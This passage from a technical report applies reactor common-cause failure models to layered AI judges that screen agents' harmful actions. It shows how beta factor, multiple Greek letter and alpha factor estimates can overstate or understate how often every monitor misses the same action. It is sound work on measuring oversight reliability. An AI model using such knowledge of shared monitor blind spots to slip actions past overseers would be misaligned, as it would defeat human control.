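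Both errors come from the 44 demands that exactly two judges missed, which account for 88 of the shared misses. The model has no category for two-judge misses, so it counts the 88 as about 29 demands that all three judges missed. Added to the 32 real ones, they make 61. For an any-layer system, the model therefore adds 29 failures that never happened. For a majority system, all 44 demands were real failures, but the model counts only 29. It also adds about two majority failures for chance coincidences between misses that the judges made alone, which raises the majority figure from 11.0% to 11.3%.

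The errors are in the same directions as in the earlier invented example of 1,000 demands. Their size depends on how common two-layer misses are.

The any-layer prediction is also impossible for these judges. The predicted number of demands that all three miss is slightly more than 61, but the Opus judge missed only 61 in total. The model uses the average miss rate for every judge, so it can predict more joint misses than the best judge's total.

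Overestimating the joint miss rate can lead an operator to make the wrong decision about adding layers. For a fixed *Q*ₜ and β, the predicted rate can never fall below β*Q*ₜ, however many layers the group has. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, similarly argues that redundancy in hardware cannot bring the failure probability below that of the common cause. This is right for a cause that defeats every component, but too pessimistic for Yang's judges. When GPT-5.5 joins the group, β rises to 242/299 = 0.809 and *Q*ₜ falls to 13.3%, so the model predicts that all four judges will miss about 60 demands, compared with 61 for three. The actual number of demands missed by every judge fell from 32 to 19. An operator who trusted the model would conclude that adding the fourth judge was a waste of money.

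### Which β?

β rose when GPT-5.5 joined partly because each judge then had three others to share a miss with instead of two. So a β for a group of four is not comparable with a β for a pair, even if the judges are equally alike.

For two judges, β has only one possible definition, the chance that one judge's miss is shared by the other. Across the three pairs of Claude judges, it averages 280/488 = 0.574. The numerator is 280 because the pairs had 140 shared misses in total, and each is a miss by two judges. This β gives the correct average rate of shared misses for a pair, 8.3% of demands. Applied to all three judges, it gives different predictions from the β of 0.754, and so does a β that counts only misses shared by all three. The predictions below include chance coincidences.

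| What counts as a shared miss | β | All three miss | At least two miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one other judge misses too | 0.754 | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| One particular other judge misses too | 0.574 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Both other judges miss too | 0.393 | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Observed | – | 5.7% | 13.6% |

The narrowest definition necessarily gives nearly the right any-layer rate, because it is based on the 32 demands that all three judges missed. But it also gives the worst majority estimate in the table. Matching the majority rate would require a β of about 0.93, which would make the any-layer estimate more than twice the observed rate, so no single β fits both decision rules.

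A published β is therefore of little use without its definition and the size of the group behind it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), for example, uses β for a different quantity, the rate at which every model in a pool gets the same question wrong. That rate is what the beta factor model is meant to predict, and for the Claude judges it would be 5.7%. Putting it into the formula as β would multiply by the miss rate a second time and give 0.8%.

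Chen also proves that, for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. Given the individual and pairwise totals for the three Claude judges, the number of demands that all three missed could have been anything from 27 to 35. The pairwise β implies 47, which is well outside this fairly narrow range.

With larger pools, pairwise figures can underestimate how often all the models fail together. Chen gave 67 language models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small count, but the statistical model's prediction was also too low on programming tasks. Pairwise overlap gave too high an estimate for the three judges because the beta factor assumes that a miss shared by two is shared by all. Chen's statistical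 model doesn't assume this, but it missed some of what makes all the language models fail on the same question.

### Values borrowed from hardware

An operator with no joint test results might look for a β in the engineering literature. A common figure for hardware is 0.1, and Jones gives a similar rule of thumb, that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. With the Claude judges' miss rate, β = 0.1 predicts that all three will miss 1.7% of demands. This is six times the estimate from independence but less than a third of the 5.7% that Yang observed. Fleming's β of 0.133 is only slightly closer, at 2.1%. For a majority system, β = 0.1 predicts 6.1%, compared with an observed 13.6%, which is hardly better than assuming independence.

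So a measured β overstates any-layer failures for these judges, while a borrowed β of 0.1 badly understates them. Understating them is more dangerous because it makes the system look safer than it is. It is also an easy mistake to make, because 0.1 has been used for decades and looks cautious compared with assuming zero.

The published values come from three kinds of evidence, none of it about language models:

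- **Reactor records.** NUREG/CR-5485 has analysts begin with generic values to find out which groups of components matter, then replace them with better estimates for those that do. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, re-estimated the generic values for the alpha factor model from events between 1997 and 2015.
- **Oil and gas records.** Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, give separate β values for different types of equipment, such as the sensors and valves that shut a process down in an emergency. The project went through about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian petroleum facilities, and its values were higher than those in many earlier sources. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated β values for this kind of equipment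 with more recent field experience.
- **Checklists.** IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, offers a method for engineers who have no failure records. They answer 37 questions about eight kinds of defence against common causes, and convert the total score into a β. The scores come from engineering judgement.

The Norwegian results are a reason for caution about the usual tables even for hardware, because people who reviewed the maintenance records found more shared failures than the tables had led them to expect.

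The checklist is hard to adapt to AI judges, though it may seem the most adaptable of the three because it is based on the design of the specific system. Several of its questions are about whether redundant channels are on separate circuit boards, whether they are in separate cabinets, and whether their signal cables take separate routes. Two copies of one judge running in different data centres could score well on all of these and still miss exactly the same actions. The standard also gives credit for diversity, such as different technologies or design teams, which is closer to what matters for AI judges. But there is no reason to expect those points to match the benefit of changing the base model.

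Govardhan Rao's project began because the train manufacturer Alstom found the checklist's values too high for its own systems, which forced it to add safety measures it might not need. An analysis of past railway incidents then traced most common-cause failures to operation, while the checklist concentrates on design. A 2024 revision of another part of the standard left the β method unchanged, and the method still does not cover artificial intelligence. An AI operator should not expect much from a general-purpose checklist that fits railways this poorly.

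Even a β from the operator's own tests can go out of date. Suppose better prompts eliminated all 60 misses that the Claude judges made alone, and changed nothing else. Their average miss rate would fall from 14.5% to 11.0%. An operator who updated *Q*ₜ but kept β at 0.754 would report that joint misses had fallen from 11.0% to 8.3%. The joint miss rate would actually still be 11.0%, and the correct β would be 1. This could happen quite often, because fixing the easy errors that only one judge makes is a natural way to improve a judge.

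### Three unequal agents and a vote

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adapts the beta factor to language models of very different quality. Three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-3B) each read the European Chemicals Agency's page on a substance and extract the official hazard statements. The system keeps each statement that at least two of them report. The task is extraction, not oversight, but the same arithmetic applies to overseers that decide by majority vote.

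An ordinary β would have been awkward here, because a shared failure rate based on the average model could easily exceed the best model's total failure rate, as it did for the Opus judge. Tunctürk and colleagues avoid this by defining the shared part as a fraction of the best agent's failures:

shared failure rate: θᶜ = γ × θᵐⁱⁿ

independent failure rate of agent *a*: (θₐ − θᶜ) / (1 − θᶜ)

Here θₐ is agent *a*'s total failure rate, and θᵐⁱⁿ is the total failure rate of the best agent. The fraction γ plays the role of β and is unrelated to the γ of the multiple Greek letter model. Dividing by 1 − θᶜ keeps each agent's total failure rate at θₐ, because its independent failures only matter on demands where the shared failure has not already occurred. The calculation also includes a failure rate for the voting step, which adding agents cannot reduce.

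They had no measurement of γ, so they tried a range of values. The table gives the whole system's estimated failure rate for a workload in which 80% of substances have more than one hazard statement. Each range in the table comes from varying the prior assumptions behind the agents' failure rates.

| γ | Voting step never fails | Voting step fails 5% of the time | Voting step fails 10% of the time |
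|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5–6.1% | 8.3–10.8% | 13.1–15.5% |
| 0.25 | 3.5–6.3% | 8.3–11.0% | 13.1–15.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.5–6.5% | 8.3–11.2% | 13.1–15.9% |
| 1 | 3.5–7.1% | 8.3–11.8% | 13.1–16.4% |

The estimated failure rate is 0.05–3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone and 8.2–12.6% for Gemini alone. A vote therefore protects against choosing the wrong model, but is not clearly more reliable than the best one. If the voting step fails 5% of the time, the vote also loses most of its advantage over Gemini.

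The formula only allows for shared failures that hit all three agents, so the table is not evidence that shared failures hardly matter. Going from no sharing to the maximum adds at most one percentage point because GPT-5-mini did not fail once in 90 runs, which keeps the shared part tiny even when γ is 1. Most of the risk to the vote comes from Gemini and Qwen failing together and outvoting GPT-5-mini. On substances with several hazard statements, Gemini failed in 7 of 69 runs and Qwen in 30 of 70. If those failures are independent, both models fail in about 4% of runs. If Qwen also fails whenever Gemini does, the figure rises to 10%, and no value of γ can represent that dependence.

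In the observed votes, however, Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, although independence predicts about three such runs. The system's measured failure rate, 1.2–5.0%, was therefore somewhat below the 3.6–6.2% that Tunctürk and colleagues had calculated from the separate agents, assuming independence and a voting step that fails once in 1,000 times. This is weak evidence that the models' errors are independent, and even weaker evidence that the models tend to fail on different runs. The test had only nine substances, each repeated ten times, and the failures clustered by substance. Of the seven substances with several statements, one accounted for all of Gemini's failures and three accounted for all of Qwen's. Even if the two models' failures were unrelated, the chance of no overlap would be 4/7. Tunctürk and colleagues make the same point, and also warn that their ranges are probably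 too narrow because the calculation treats repeated runs as separate evidence.

The only wrong vote in 90 began with a server error that removed Gemini's answer. The system then required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. An oversight system with a majority rule could fail in the same way whenever a judge times out, and the analyst can add the timeout directly to the system diagram.

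The cap on the shared part solves one of the problems with the Claude judges. Opus, the best of them, missed 10.9% of demands, so the predicted rate of shared misses can no longer exceed that. Setting γ to 32/61, the proportion of Opus's misses that both other judges shared, gives an any-layer rate of 5.8%, close to the observed 5.7%. But the majority estimate is then only 7.9%, and even with γ at 1 it reaches 11.1%, against an observed 13.6%. The shortfall again comes from demands that two judges missed and the third caught.

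## The multiple Greek letter model: separate fractions for two, three and more layers

The multiple Greek letter (MGL) model can represent demands that some judges miss and others catch. It keeps *Q*ₜ and β from the beta factor model and adds a fraction for each layer beyond the second. Most risk assessments of US nuclear plants use either this model or the alpha factor model.

Each fraction is a conditional probability. Take one judge from a group of four, and suppose it has missed a demand:

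- β is the chance that at least one other judge missed it too;
- γ is the chance that at least two others missed it, given that at least one did;
- δ is the chance that all three others missed it, given that at least two did.

Multiplying these by the judge's miss rate gives the chance that all four miss. For a demand that exactly three judges miss, the last factor is 1 − δ instead of δ. The result is then divided by three, because each judge belongs to three different groups of three. The full set for four layers is:

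- *Q*₁ = (1 − β)*Q*ₜ
- *Q*₂ = β(1 − γ)*Q*ₜ / 3
- *Q*₃ = βγ(1 − δ)*Q*ₜ / 3
- *Q*₄ = βγδ*Q*ₜ

For a group of any size, it is easier to number the fractions. Let ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = β, ρ₃ = γ, ρ₄ = δ and so on, with ρₘ₊₁ = 0 because no layer is left to share the miss. Then

*Q*ₖ = ρ₁ρ₂…ρₖ · (1 − ρₖ₊₁) · *Q*ₜ / C(*m*−1, *k*−1).

Setting γ and δ to 1 makes *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ zero, which turns this back into the beta factor model.

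The estimator for β is the same as before. Each later fraction drops the smallest remaining group from the count:

- γ = (3*n*₃ + 4*n*₄) / (2*n*₂ + 3*n*₃ + 4*n*₄)
- δ = 4*n*₄ / (3*n*₃ + 4*n*₄)

In general, ρₖ is the number of misses shared by at least *k* layers, divided by the number shared by at least *k* − 1.

### Four judges and three fractions

The four judges in Yang's data made 299 misses between them, so *Q*ₜ is 299/2,240, or 13.35%. The last column of the table gives the fractions for four independent judges with the same average miss rate.

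| Fraction | Calculation | Value | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 242/299 | 0.809 | 0.35 |
| γ | 142/242 | 0.587 | 0.14 |
| δ | 76/142 | 0.535 | 0.05 |

With independent judges, the fractions would fall quickly, because each one requires a further coincidence. The measured fractions stay above a half.

δ is the chance that all four judges miss a demand, given that one judge and at least two of the other three have missed it. It is easy to confuse with the chance that a fourth judge misses what three particular judges have missed, which is higher, at 76/98 or 78% on average. An operator who entered 0.78 as δ would get a joint miss rate of 4.9%.

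With the correct fractions, the model gives

*Q*₄ = 0.809 × 0.587 × 0.535 × 13.35% = 3.4%,

which is the observed 19 demands out of 560.

The exact match is not evidence for the MGL model, because the model's four parameters are estimated from four counts and the formula for *Q*₄ reverses the estimators. The model would match any other set of counts, however badly the judges fitted its assumptions. A test of the model would estimate the fractions on one set of demands and use them to predict the joint misses on another.

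The extra fractions provide one set of numbers that works for every decision rule, which no single β could do for the three Claude judges. The table leaves out chance coincidences.

| Objections needed to stop an action | The system fails when | Observed, and MGL | Beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | all four judges miss | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Two | at least three miss | 7.3% | 10.8% |
| Three | at least two miss | 16.3% | 10.8% |

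The published totals allow one check that the fit doesn't guarantee the model will pass. Suppose the operator drops one of the four judges to save money. The model treats the judges as interchangeable, so it predicts that the remaining three will all miss the same 24 or 25 demands, approximately, whichever judge is dropped. The actual number is 19, 22, 25 or 32, depending on the judge. Dropping GPT-5.5 gives 32, about 30% more joint misses than the model predicted.

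### Why pairwise overlap is not enough

Operators need γ and δ because these don't follow from how much each pair of judges overlaps. The pairwise correlations that people usually report for groups of language models are therefore not enough. An invented example with three judges and four demands shows why.

| | Demand 1 | Demand 2 | Demand 3 | Demand 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | A and B miss | A and C miss | B and C miss | nobody misses |
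| Second pattern | all three miss | only A misses | only B misses | only C misses |

In both patterns, each judge misses two demands in four, and each pair of judges shares one of those misses. Independent judges would overlap by the same amount, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the three judges never all miss the same demand in the first pattern, while they do so on a quarter of demands in the second. The MGL fractions distinguish the patterns, because β is 1 and γ is 0 in the first, while β is 0.5 and γ is 1 in the second.

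The example illustrates Chen's proof about pairwise correlations, which Chen presents as a classical fact about probability. An operator who tests judges two at a time, on different demands for each pair, cannot recover γ from the results, so all the judges have to read the same demands.

Pairwise figures can still give a good estimate if the analyst adds a reasonable assumption, such as that each demand has its own difficulty and that judges miss independently once the difficulty is fixed. If difficulty follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves, unrelated to the beta factor), the average miss rate and the average pairwise overlap are enough to predict the rest. For the three Claude judges, this predicts that all three will miss about 33 demands, and they missed 32. For the four judges, it predicts about 19, the number observed. These matches are better evidence than the MGL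 model's exact match, because the fit did not use the number of demands that three or four judges missed.

The approach may work less well for large groups, such as Chen's 67 language models, which all failed together on 17 mathematics problems (5.2%). A pairwise model with one average correlation predicted 2.1%. Fitting all 2,211 pairs separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%, so averaging explains little of the shortfall. A different kind of model, which allows more extreme joint failures, predicted 2.6%. When Chen drew smaller pools at random from the 67, the single-correlation model was accurate for pools of two, as it has to be, but its shortfall grew steadily with the size of the pool.

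Chen attributes this to a few questions that defeat every model. If 5% of questions do, all the models will fail together on at least 5% of questions, however many models are in the pool. The standard pairwise model instead predicts that this rate will keep falling towards zero as the pool grows. The MGL model can represent such questions, because its later fractions can rise towards 1.

There are several reasons not to apply Chen's figures directly to oversight. The 95% interval for the 5.2% is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the main result comes from a single mathematics benchmark. A harder set of the same kind of problems gave 13 joint failures in 298, and a programming test with 18 models gave 5 in 63.

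Joint misses also depend on the format of the task. On a multiple-choice science test, Chen found no question out of 130 that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options and made the models write their own answers, every model got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. A judge's choice between "allow" and "block" is closer to a multiple-choice test, so large panels of judges may not fall short of pairwise predictions in the same way. Fixed options don't prevent all joint misses, however, since Yang's judges chose from four verdicts and still missed 19 demands together.

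Some of the 17 failures could also be errors in the answer key or the grading. Chen had already regraded all the answers after finding that an earlier grader had marked one model's accuracy 26 percentage points too low. A test of AI judges can have the same problem. If someone labels a harmless action "block" and every judge correctly allows it, the log shows a joint miss. An operator should therefore read the 19 demands that every judge missed before trusting the estimate. If five turned out to be harmless, the joint miss rate would fall from 3.4% to 2.5%.

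Anyone who does fit a pairwise model should check which type of correlation it uses. The standard model uses the correlation between the AI models' underlying tendencies to fail, which is stronger than the ordinary correlation between their right-or-wrong scores. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the ordinary correlation and predicted that all 67 models would fail on only 0.16% of questions, which made the observed rate look 32 times the prediction instead of about 2.5 times. Yang's published correlations are also ordinary ones.

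### Intervals that are too narrow

The MGL estimators count misses by individual judges, which makes it easy to overstate how much evidence there is. For the three Claude judges, γ is 96/184, or 0.522. It looks like a proportion from 184 trials, and the usual formula for such a proportion gives a standard error of

√(0.522 × 0.478 / 184) = 0.037.

But the 184 misses come from 76 demands, 44 that two judges missed and 32 that all three missed, so they are not separate trials. Moving one demand from the first group to the second changes three misses at once.

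The correct calculation starts from the demands. Let *p* be the proportion of the 76 that all three judges missed, which is 32/76, or 0.421. Its standard error is √(0.421 × 0.579 / 76) = 0.057. In terms of *p*,

γ = 3*p* / (2 + *p*),

and near this value of *p*, a small change in *p* produces a change in γ about 1.02 times as large. The standard error of γ is therefore about 0.058. The 95% interval widens from 0.45–0.59 to 0.41–0.64.

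With four judges, the error is larger for the later fractions.

| Fraction | Value | Standard error, counting misses | Standard error, counting demands | Number of demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.809 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 148 |
| γ | 0.587 | 0.032 | 0.051 | 91 |
| δ | 0.535 | 0.042 | 0.078 | 41 |

The difference is small enough to ignore for β, but the correct standard error for δ is almost twice as large because the estimate depends on only 41 demands, each contributing three or four misses.

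These errors make the interval for the joint miss rate too narrow. An analyst who treated every verdict as a separate trial, and combined the uncertainty in *Q*ₜ, β, γ and δ as if their errors were unrelated, would report 3.4% with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 4.1%. Treating the result as 19 demands out of 560 gives the same estimate, but an interval from about 2% to just over 5%. An operator who planned for the upper limit of the narrower interval would be planning for too few joint misses.

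The general solution is to resample whole demands, keeping all the judges' verdicts on each demand together, and recalculate the fractions for each resample. Yang used 4,000 such resamples to get intervals for another measure of overlap. The alpha factor model avoids the problem more directly, because its fractions are based on counts of demands. Neither method helps if the test set contains many near-copies of the same harmful action, since those are not separate trials either.

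### Software that stops at δ

A group of five layers needs a fourth fraction, usually called ε, for the chance that a miss shared by at least four layers is shared by all five. Some fault-tree software has no field for it. According to PTC's help page *MGL (Multiple Greek Letter) Model*, the company's reliability software accepts only β, γ and δ, and sets the later fractions to zero for larger groups. Zero is the most optimistic value possible, because it means that a cause can defeat any four of the layers but never all five.

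Suppose five similar judges face 1,000 demands. Exactly one judge misses 60 of them, exactly two miss 40, three miss 20, four miss 10, and all five miss 30. The judges miss 7.8% of demands on average, and all five miss 3.0% together. If ε is zero, the software assigns the all-five event a probability of zero and moves those misses to the groups of four. Its estimate of how often exactly four judges miss is then 4.75% of demands, when the real figure is 1%.

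The result might not be exactly zero, because the software may add coincidences, such as one cause defeating four judges while something else defeats the fifth. Here they would bring the joint miss rate to about 0.3%, a tenth of the correct figure. Under an any-layer rule, only the joint miss rate matters, and a very low rate for five layers could easily be mistaken for the benefit of adding another judge.

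The cruder beta factor model is safer here. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* describes it as the program's default option, and it includes the event in which the whole group fails, whatever the group's size. For the five judges, it would predict a joint miss rate of 6.6%, which is more than double the correct figure but errs on the side of caution. Switching to the program's alpha factor option would not help, because it has a similar limit.

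Other tools may handle large groups differently, so an operator with five or more layers should check the documentation and then the output. The quickest check is to look at the probability of the event that contains every layer in the group. If that event is missing or its probability is zero, the analyst can calculate each *Q*ₖ from the test counts and enter all the events by hand. Adding only the missing event would count some misses twice, because the software has already counted them in the groups of four.

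## The alpha factor model: shares of failure events

The alpha factor model starts from demands, where the beta factor and multiple Greek letter models start from the misses of individual layers. Any demand that at least one layer misses counts as one *failure event*, however many layers miss it. The three Claude judges produced 136 events in 560 harmful actions. Each alpha factor, αₖ, is the fraction of events in which exactly *k* layers miss:

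αₖ = *n*ₖ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ)

With counts of 60, 44 and 32, this gives:

- α₁ = 60/136 = 0.441
- α₂ = 44/136 = 0.324
- α₃ = 32/136 = 0.235

A fraction of events is easy to confuse with a fraction of misses. The judges shared 56% of their events (α₂ + α₃) but 75% of their misses (β), because a demand that all three miss is one event and three misses. To convert between the two, the analyst needs the average number of layers that miss in each event:

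αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ + … + *m*αₘ

For the Claude judges, αₜ is 244/136, or 1.79.

### Two formulas for one set of counts

NUREG/CR-5485 has two formulas for turning alpha factors into joint miss probabilities. The right one depends on how the operator tested the components. If every test covered the whole group at once (*simultaneous* or *non-staggered* testing), the formula is

*Q*ₖ = *k* · αₖ · *Q*ₜ / (C(*m*−1, *k*−1) · αₜ).

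If the operator tested the components one at a time in turn (*staggered* testing), it is

*Q*ₖ = αₖ · *Q*ₜ / C(*m*−1, *k*−1).

Here are both formulas applied to the Claude judges, whose *Q*ₜ is 14.5%.

| | Observed | Simultaneous formula | Staggered formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular judge misses alone (*Q*₁) | 3.6% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| One particular pair misses (*Q*₂) | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
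| All three miss (*Q*₃) | 5.7% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| At least two miss | 13.6% | 13.6% | 10.5% |

The simultaneous formula is correct here, though its exact match, like the MGL model's, is guaranteed. The staggered formula underestimates the any-layer failure rate by 40% and the majority failure rate by 23%. It counts some joint misses as lone misses, but *Q*₁ + 2*Q*₂ + *Q*₃ still comes to 14.5%, so an analyst who checks only that total will not notice the mistake.

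For the event in which every layer misses, the staggered formula gives αₜ/*m* times the simultaneous result. With all four of Yang's judges, αₜ is 2.02, so using the staggered formula by mistake halves the estimated joint miss rate, from 3.4% to 1.7%. The error is larger for reactor equipment, because almost all its failure events involve a single component, which makes αₜ close to 1 and the two results differ by a factor of nearly *m*.

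### Where the difference comes from

Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, works through the two kinds of testing for a group of three components, such as pumps. In a simultaneous test, the crew starts all three pumps together, so every possible failure, whether of pump A alone, of A and B, or of all three, has one chance to appear.

In a staggered scheme, the crew tests pump A, then some time later pump B, then pump C. If a pump fails its test, the crew immediately tests the other two. Over a full cycle, the crew can detect a fault confined to A only at A's scheduled test. It can detect a fault that disables A and B at either pump's scheduled test, and one that disables all three at any of the three. A failure of *k* pumps therefore has *k* chances to be detected for every one that a single failure has, so the records contain proportionately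 more joint events.

In symbols, simultaneous testing makes *n*ₖ proportional to C(*m*, *k*)*Q*ₖ. Staggered testing makes it proportional to *k* · C(*m*, *k*)*Q*ₖ, which equals *m* · C(*m*−1, *k*−1)*Q*ₖ. Since the terms C(*m*−1, *k*−1)*Q*ₖ add up to *Q*ₜ, dividing by the total gives

αₖ = C(*m*−1, *k*−1)*Q*ₖ / *Q*ₜ,

and rearranging this gives the staggered formula. The simultaneous formula contains an extra *k* because it has to turn events into misses. Staggered testing has already applied that weighting to the counts.

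### Which kind of testing does an AI log resemble?

Layers that all judge the same input count as tested simultaneously, even if they judge it at different times, as long as nobody changes it in between. The simultaneous formula therefore applies to all four of Yang's judges, even though the GPT-5.5 verdicts are older than the others. Degonish notes that even reactor crews don't start every component at exactly the same time in a non-staggered test.

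Some ways of saving money on testing would produce staggered data. For example, an operator might send each harmful test action to one randomly chosen judge and show it to the other two only if the first misses it. The log would then contain every demand that all three judges miss but leave out many that only one or two miss, because the chosen judge would often catch them. If the Claude judges behaved as they did in Yang's test, the three shares in such a log would average 60/244, 88/244 and 96/244, so α₃ would be 0.393 instead of 0.235.

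| How the operator collects the verdicts | α₃ | *Q*₃ from the simultaneous formula | *Q*₃ from the staggered formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge reads every action | 0.235 | **5.7%** | 3.4% |
| One judge reads each action, and the others read it only after a miss | 0.393 | 8.0% | **5.7%** |

The bold figures are correct. Using the wrong formula on the second log overstates the joint miss rate by 40%, which is wasteful but less dangerous than understating it.

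Auditing the judges in turn has the same effect if each miss triggers a check of the others. The operator might test Haiku in January, Opus in February and Sonnet in March, using fresh actions each time and showing every missed action to the other two judges. Without these follow-up checks, the audits measure only each judge's individual miss rate. Every event looks like a lone miss, so α₁ is 1 and both formulas give a joint miss rate of zero. Reactor crews also run staggered tests without follow-up, but they can still find shared failures because a seized pump will usually still be seized when its turn comes. Testing the second judge on fresh actions doesn't show whether it would also have missed the action that the first judge missed.

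If each layer of a live system reviews only the actions the previous layer allowed, neither formula fits the system's log, because the later layers' verdicts on blocked actions are missing. The simplest remedy is to run every layer on a labelled test set, with blocking switched off, and use the simultaneous formula.

### Diesel generators and a missing factor of two

Reactor analysts have the opposite difficulty, because their failure records generally don't include the type of testing, and a single US plant may use both types. Diesel generators are among the few clear cases. Plants test them one at a time to keep backup power available, and if one is out of order, the operating rules call for a check on the other within 24 hours.

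The industry records that Degonish uses contain about 145 failures of a single generator to start and one event that stopped both generators of a pair. This gives α₂ = 0.0068. If a generator fails to start 2.22 times in 1,000 demands, the simultaneous formula predicts 3.0 joint failures in 100,000 demands and the staggered formula predicts 1.5.

Degonish's final results don't show this twofold difference. They use a slightly higher α₂ of 0.0087, which includes generic data from other equipment, and list 1.9 joint failures in 100,000 for both formulas. The figure for simultaneous testing should be 3.8. The listed *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ add up to less than *Q*ₜ for the simultaneous formula but to the right total for the other, so the calculation seems to have left out the factor *k*, which is 2 for a pair. Degonish concludes that the final probabilities are generally close whichever type of testing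 the analyst assumes, but with the missing factor restored, choosing the wrong formula doubles or halves the probability of a joint failure.

The error doesn't affect Degonish's practical advice, which is to use only the simultaneous formula and correct the counts. When an analyst can show that the data came from staggered tests, they divide each *n*ₖ by *k* before calculating the alpha factors. For the log from the randomly chosen judge, this changes the ratio of the counts from 60 : 88 : 96 back to 60 : 44 : 32. For all other equipment, Degonish would treat the generic industry values as if they came from simultaneous tests. An AI operator would do well to adopt the same rule, because the software then needs only one formula and the operator can record the testing method with the data.

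### From event counts to an interval

Each of the 136 events belongs to exactly one category, depending on whether one, two or three judges missed. If the events are separate pieces of evidence, the counts follow a *multinomial distribution*, which extends the statistics of coin tosses to more than two outcomes. The likelihood of the observed counts is proportional to

α₁⁶⁰ · α₂⁴⁴ · α₃³².

Counts of individual misses do not follow this distribution, which is why the simple intervals for the Greek letters were too narrow.

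A multinomial likelihood combines easily with a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a set of fractions that add up to one. The analyst expresses knowledge from before the test as parameters *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃, which act like counts of imaginary earlier events. After the test, the parameters become *A*₁ + *n*₁, *A*₂ + *n*₂ and *A*₃ + *n*₃.

Setting all three parameters to 1 treats every combination of fractions as equally plausible before the test. (Reactor data could also supply starting values, though they describe pumps and valves.) The test of the Claude judges then raises the parameters to 61, 45 and 33. The mean estimate of α₃ is 33/139, or 0.237. Alone, α₃ follows a beta distribution with parameters 33 and 106. Its 95% range, which any spreadsheet can calculate, is about 0.17 to 0.31. If the operator later runs another test, they add the new counts to these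 parameters.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998) recommends using the mean of this distribution instead of the raw fraction. With 136 events the two hardly differ, but they can differ a lot in a small test. If an operator records only ten events, six with one judge missing and four with two, the raw estimate of α₃ is zero, which would mean that the three judges never all miss the same demand. With the same starting values of 1, the mean is 1/13, or 7.7%, and the 95% range runs from 0.2% to 26%. Much of the 7.7% comes from the starting values, so it is unreliable, but the width of the range shows that ten events cannot rule out a serious joint miss rate.

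The interval for α₃ is not yet an interval for the joint miss rate, which also depends on how often events occur. When one simultaneous test supplies both, the formula for all three judges reduces to

*Q*₃ = α₃ × (events / demands) = 0.235 × 136/560 = 5.7%.

Both factors are uncertain. The easiest way to allow for that is to calculate a 95% interval directly from the 32 joint misses in 560 demands, which gives about 4.1% to 8.0%. The Dirichlet interval is more useful when the two factors come from different sources, such as when an operator measures *Q*ₜ locally and takes the alpha factors from someone else's larger test. The analyst can then draw many values of each from their distributions, put each pair through the formula and measure the spread of the results.

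### Converting alpha factors to Greek letters and back

Alpha factors and Greek letters contain the same information. For three layers tested simultaneously,

- β = (2α₂ + 3α₃) / αₜ
- γ = 3α₃ / (2α₂ + 3α₃)

For the Claude judges, these fractions give 0.754 and 0.522, the same values calculated earlier from misses. A fourth layer adds 4α₄ to the numerator and denominator of each fraction and introduces a third parameter, δ = 4α₄ / (3α₃ + 4α₄).

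To go the other way, the analyst first finds what fraction of misses belongs to each category, then divides by the number of layers involved:

- α₁ is proportional to 1 − β, or 0.246
- α₂ is proportional to β(1 − γ)/2, or 0.180
- α₃ is proportional to βγ/3, or 0.131

These add up to 0.557, and dividing each by that total gives 0.441, 0.324 and 0.235 again.

For data from staggered tests, the conversion simplifies to β = α₂ + α₃ and γ = α₃/(α₂ + α₃). An analyst who mistakenly applied these formulas to Yang's data would get a β of 0.559 instead of 0.754.

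Since each set of parameters determines the other, the two models give the same point estimates from the same counts. Their parameters also go out of date in the same way. In the earlier example, where better prompts eliminated only the misses by a single judge, an operator who updated *Q*ₜ but kept the old alpha factors or Greek letters would predict that all three judges miss the same demand 4.3% of the time, when the real figure is still 5.7%. The beta factor's 8.3% is too high, which is the safer error.

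The conversion also removes most of the statistical objection to the MGL model. An analyst who needs MGL parameters for a piece of software can draw sets of alpha factors from the Dirichlet distribution and convert each set. The resulting intervals for β and γ will have the right width because they are based on counts of failure events. The remaining difference between the models is which fractions are easier to record, check and update.

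### Keeping records by event

Reactor analysts routinely split an event when the evidence is ambiguous. In one case that Degonish lists, one of five diesel generators failed and the other four each had a weight of 0.1, roughly the chance that the fault would have stopped them too. To apply this event to a plant with only two generators, Degonish averages over the ten possible pairs and counts it as 0.468 of a single failure and 0.046 of a joint one.

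The same bookkeeping would help with doubtful labels in a test of AI judges. Suppose all three judges allowed an action labeled "block", and a person who rereads it thinks there is a 60% chance that it was harmful. The operator can enter it as 0.6 of a demand and 0.6 of a three-judge event, which is better than arguing about whether to keep it.

Averaging over subgroups is also necessary whenever the number of layers changes, because alpha factors, like β, depend on group size. α₃ is 0.149 in Yang's group of four judges and 0.235 in the group of three Claude judges, partly because a miss by exactly three judges is a miss by the whole group when there are only three. If an operator drops one of four judges at random, a demand that exactly three of them missed has a three-in-four chance of becoming a two-judge miss and a one-in-four chance of becoming a miss by all three remaining judges.

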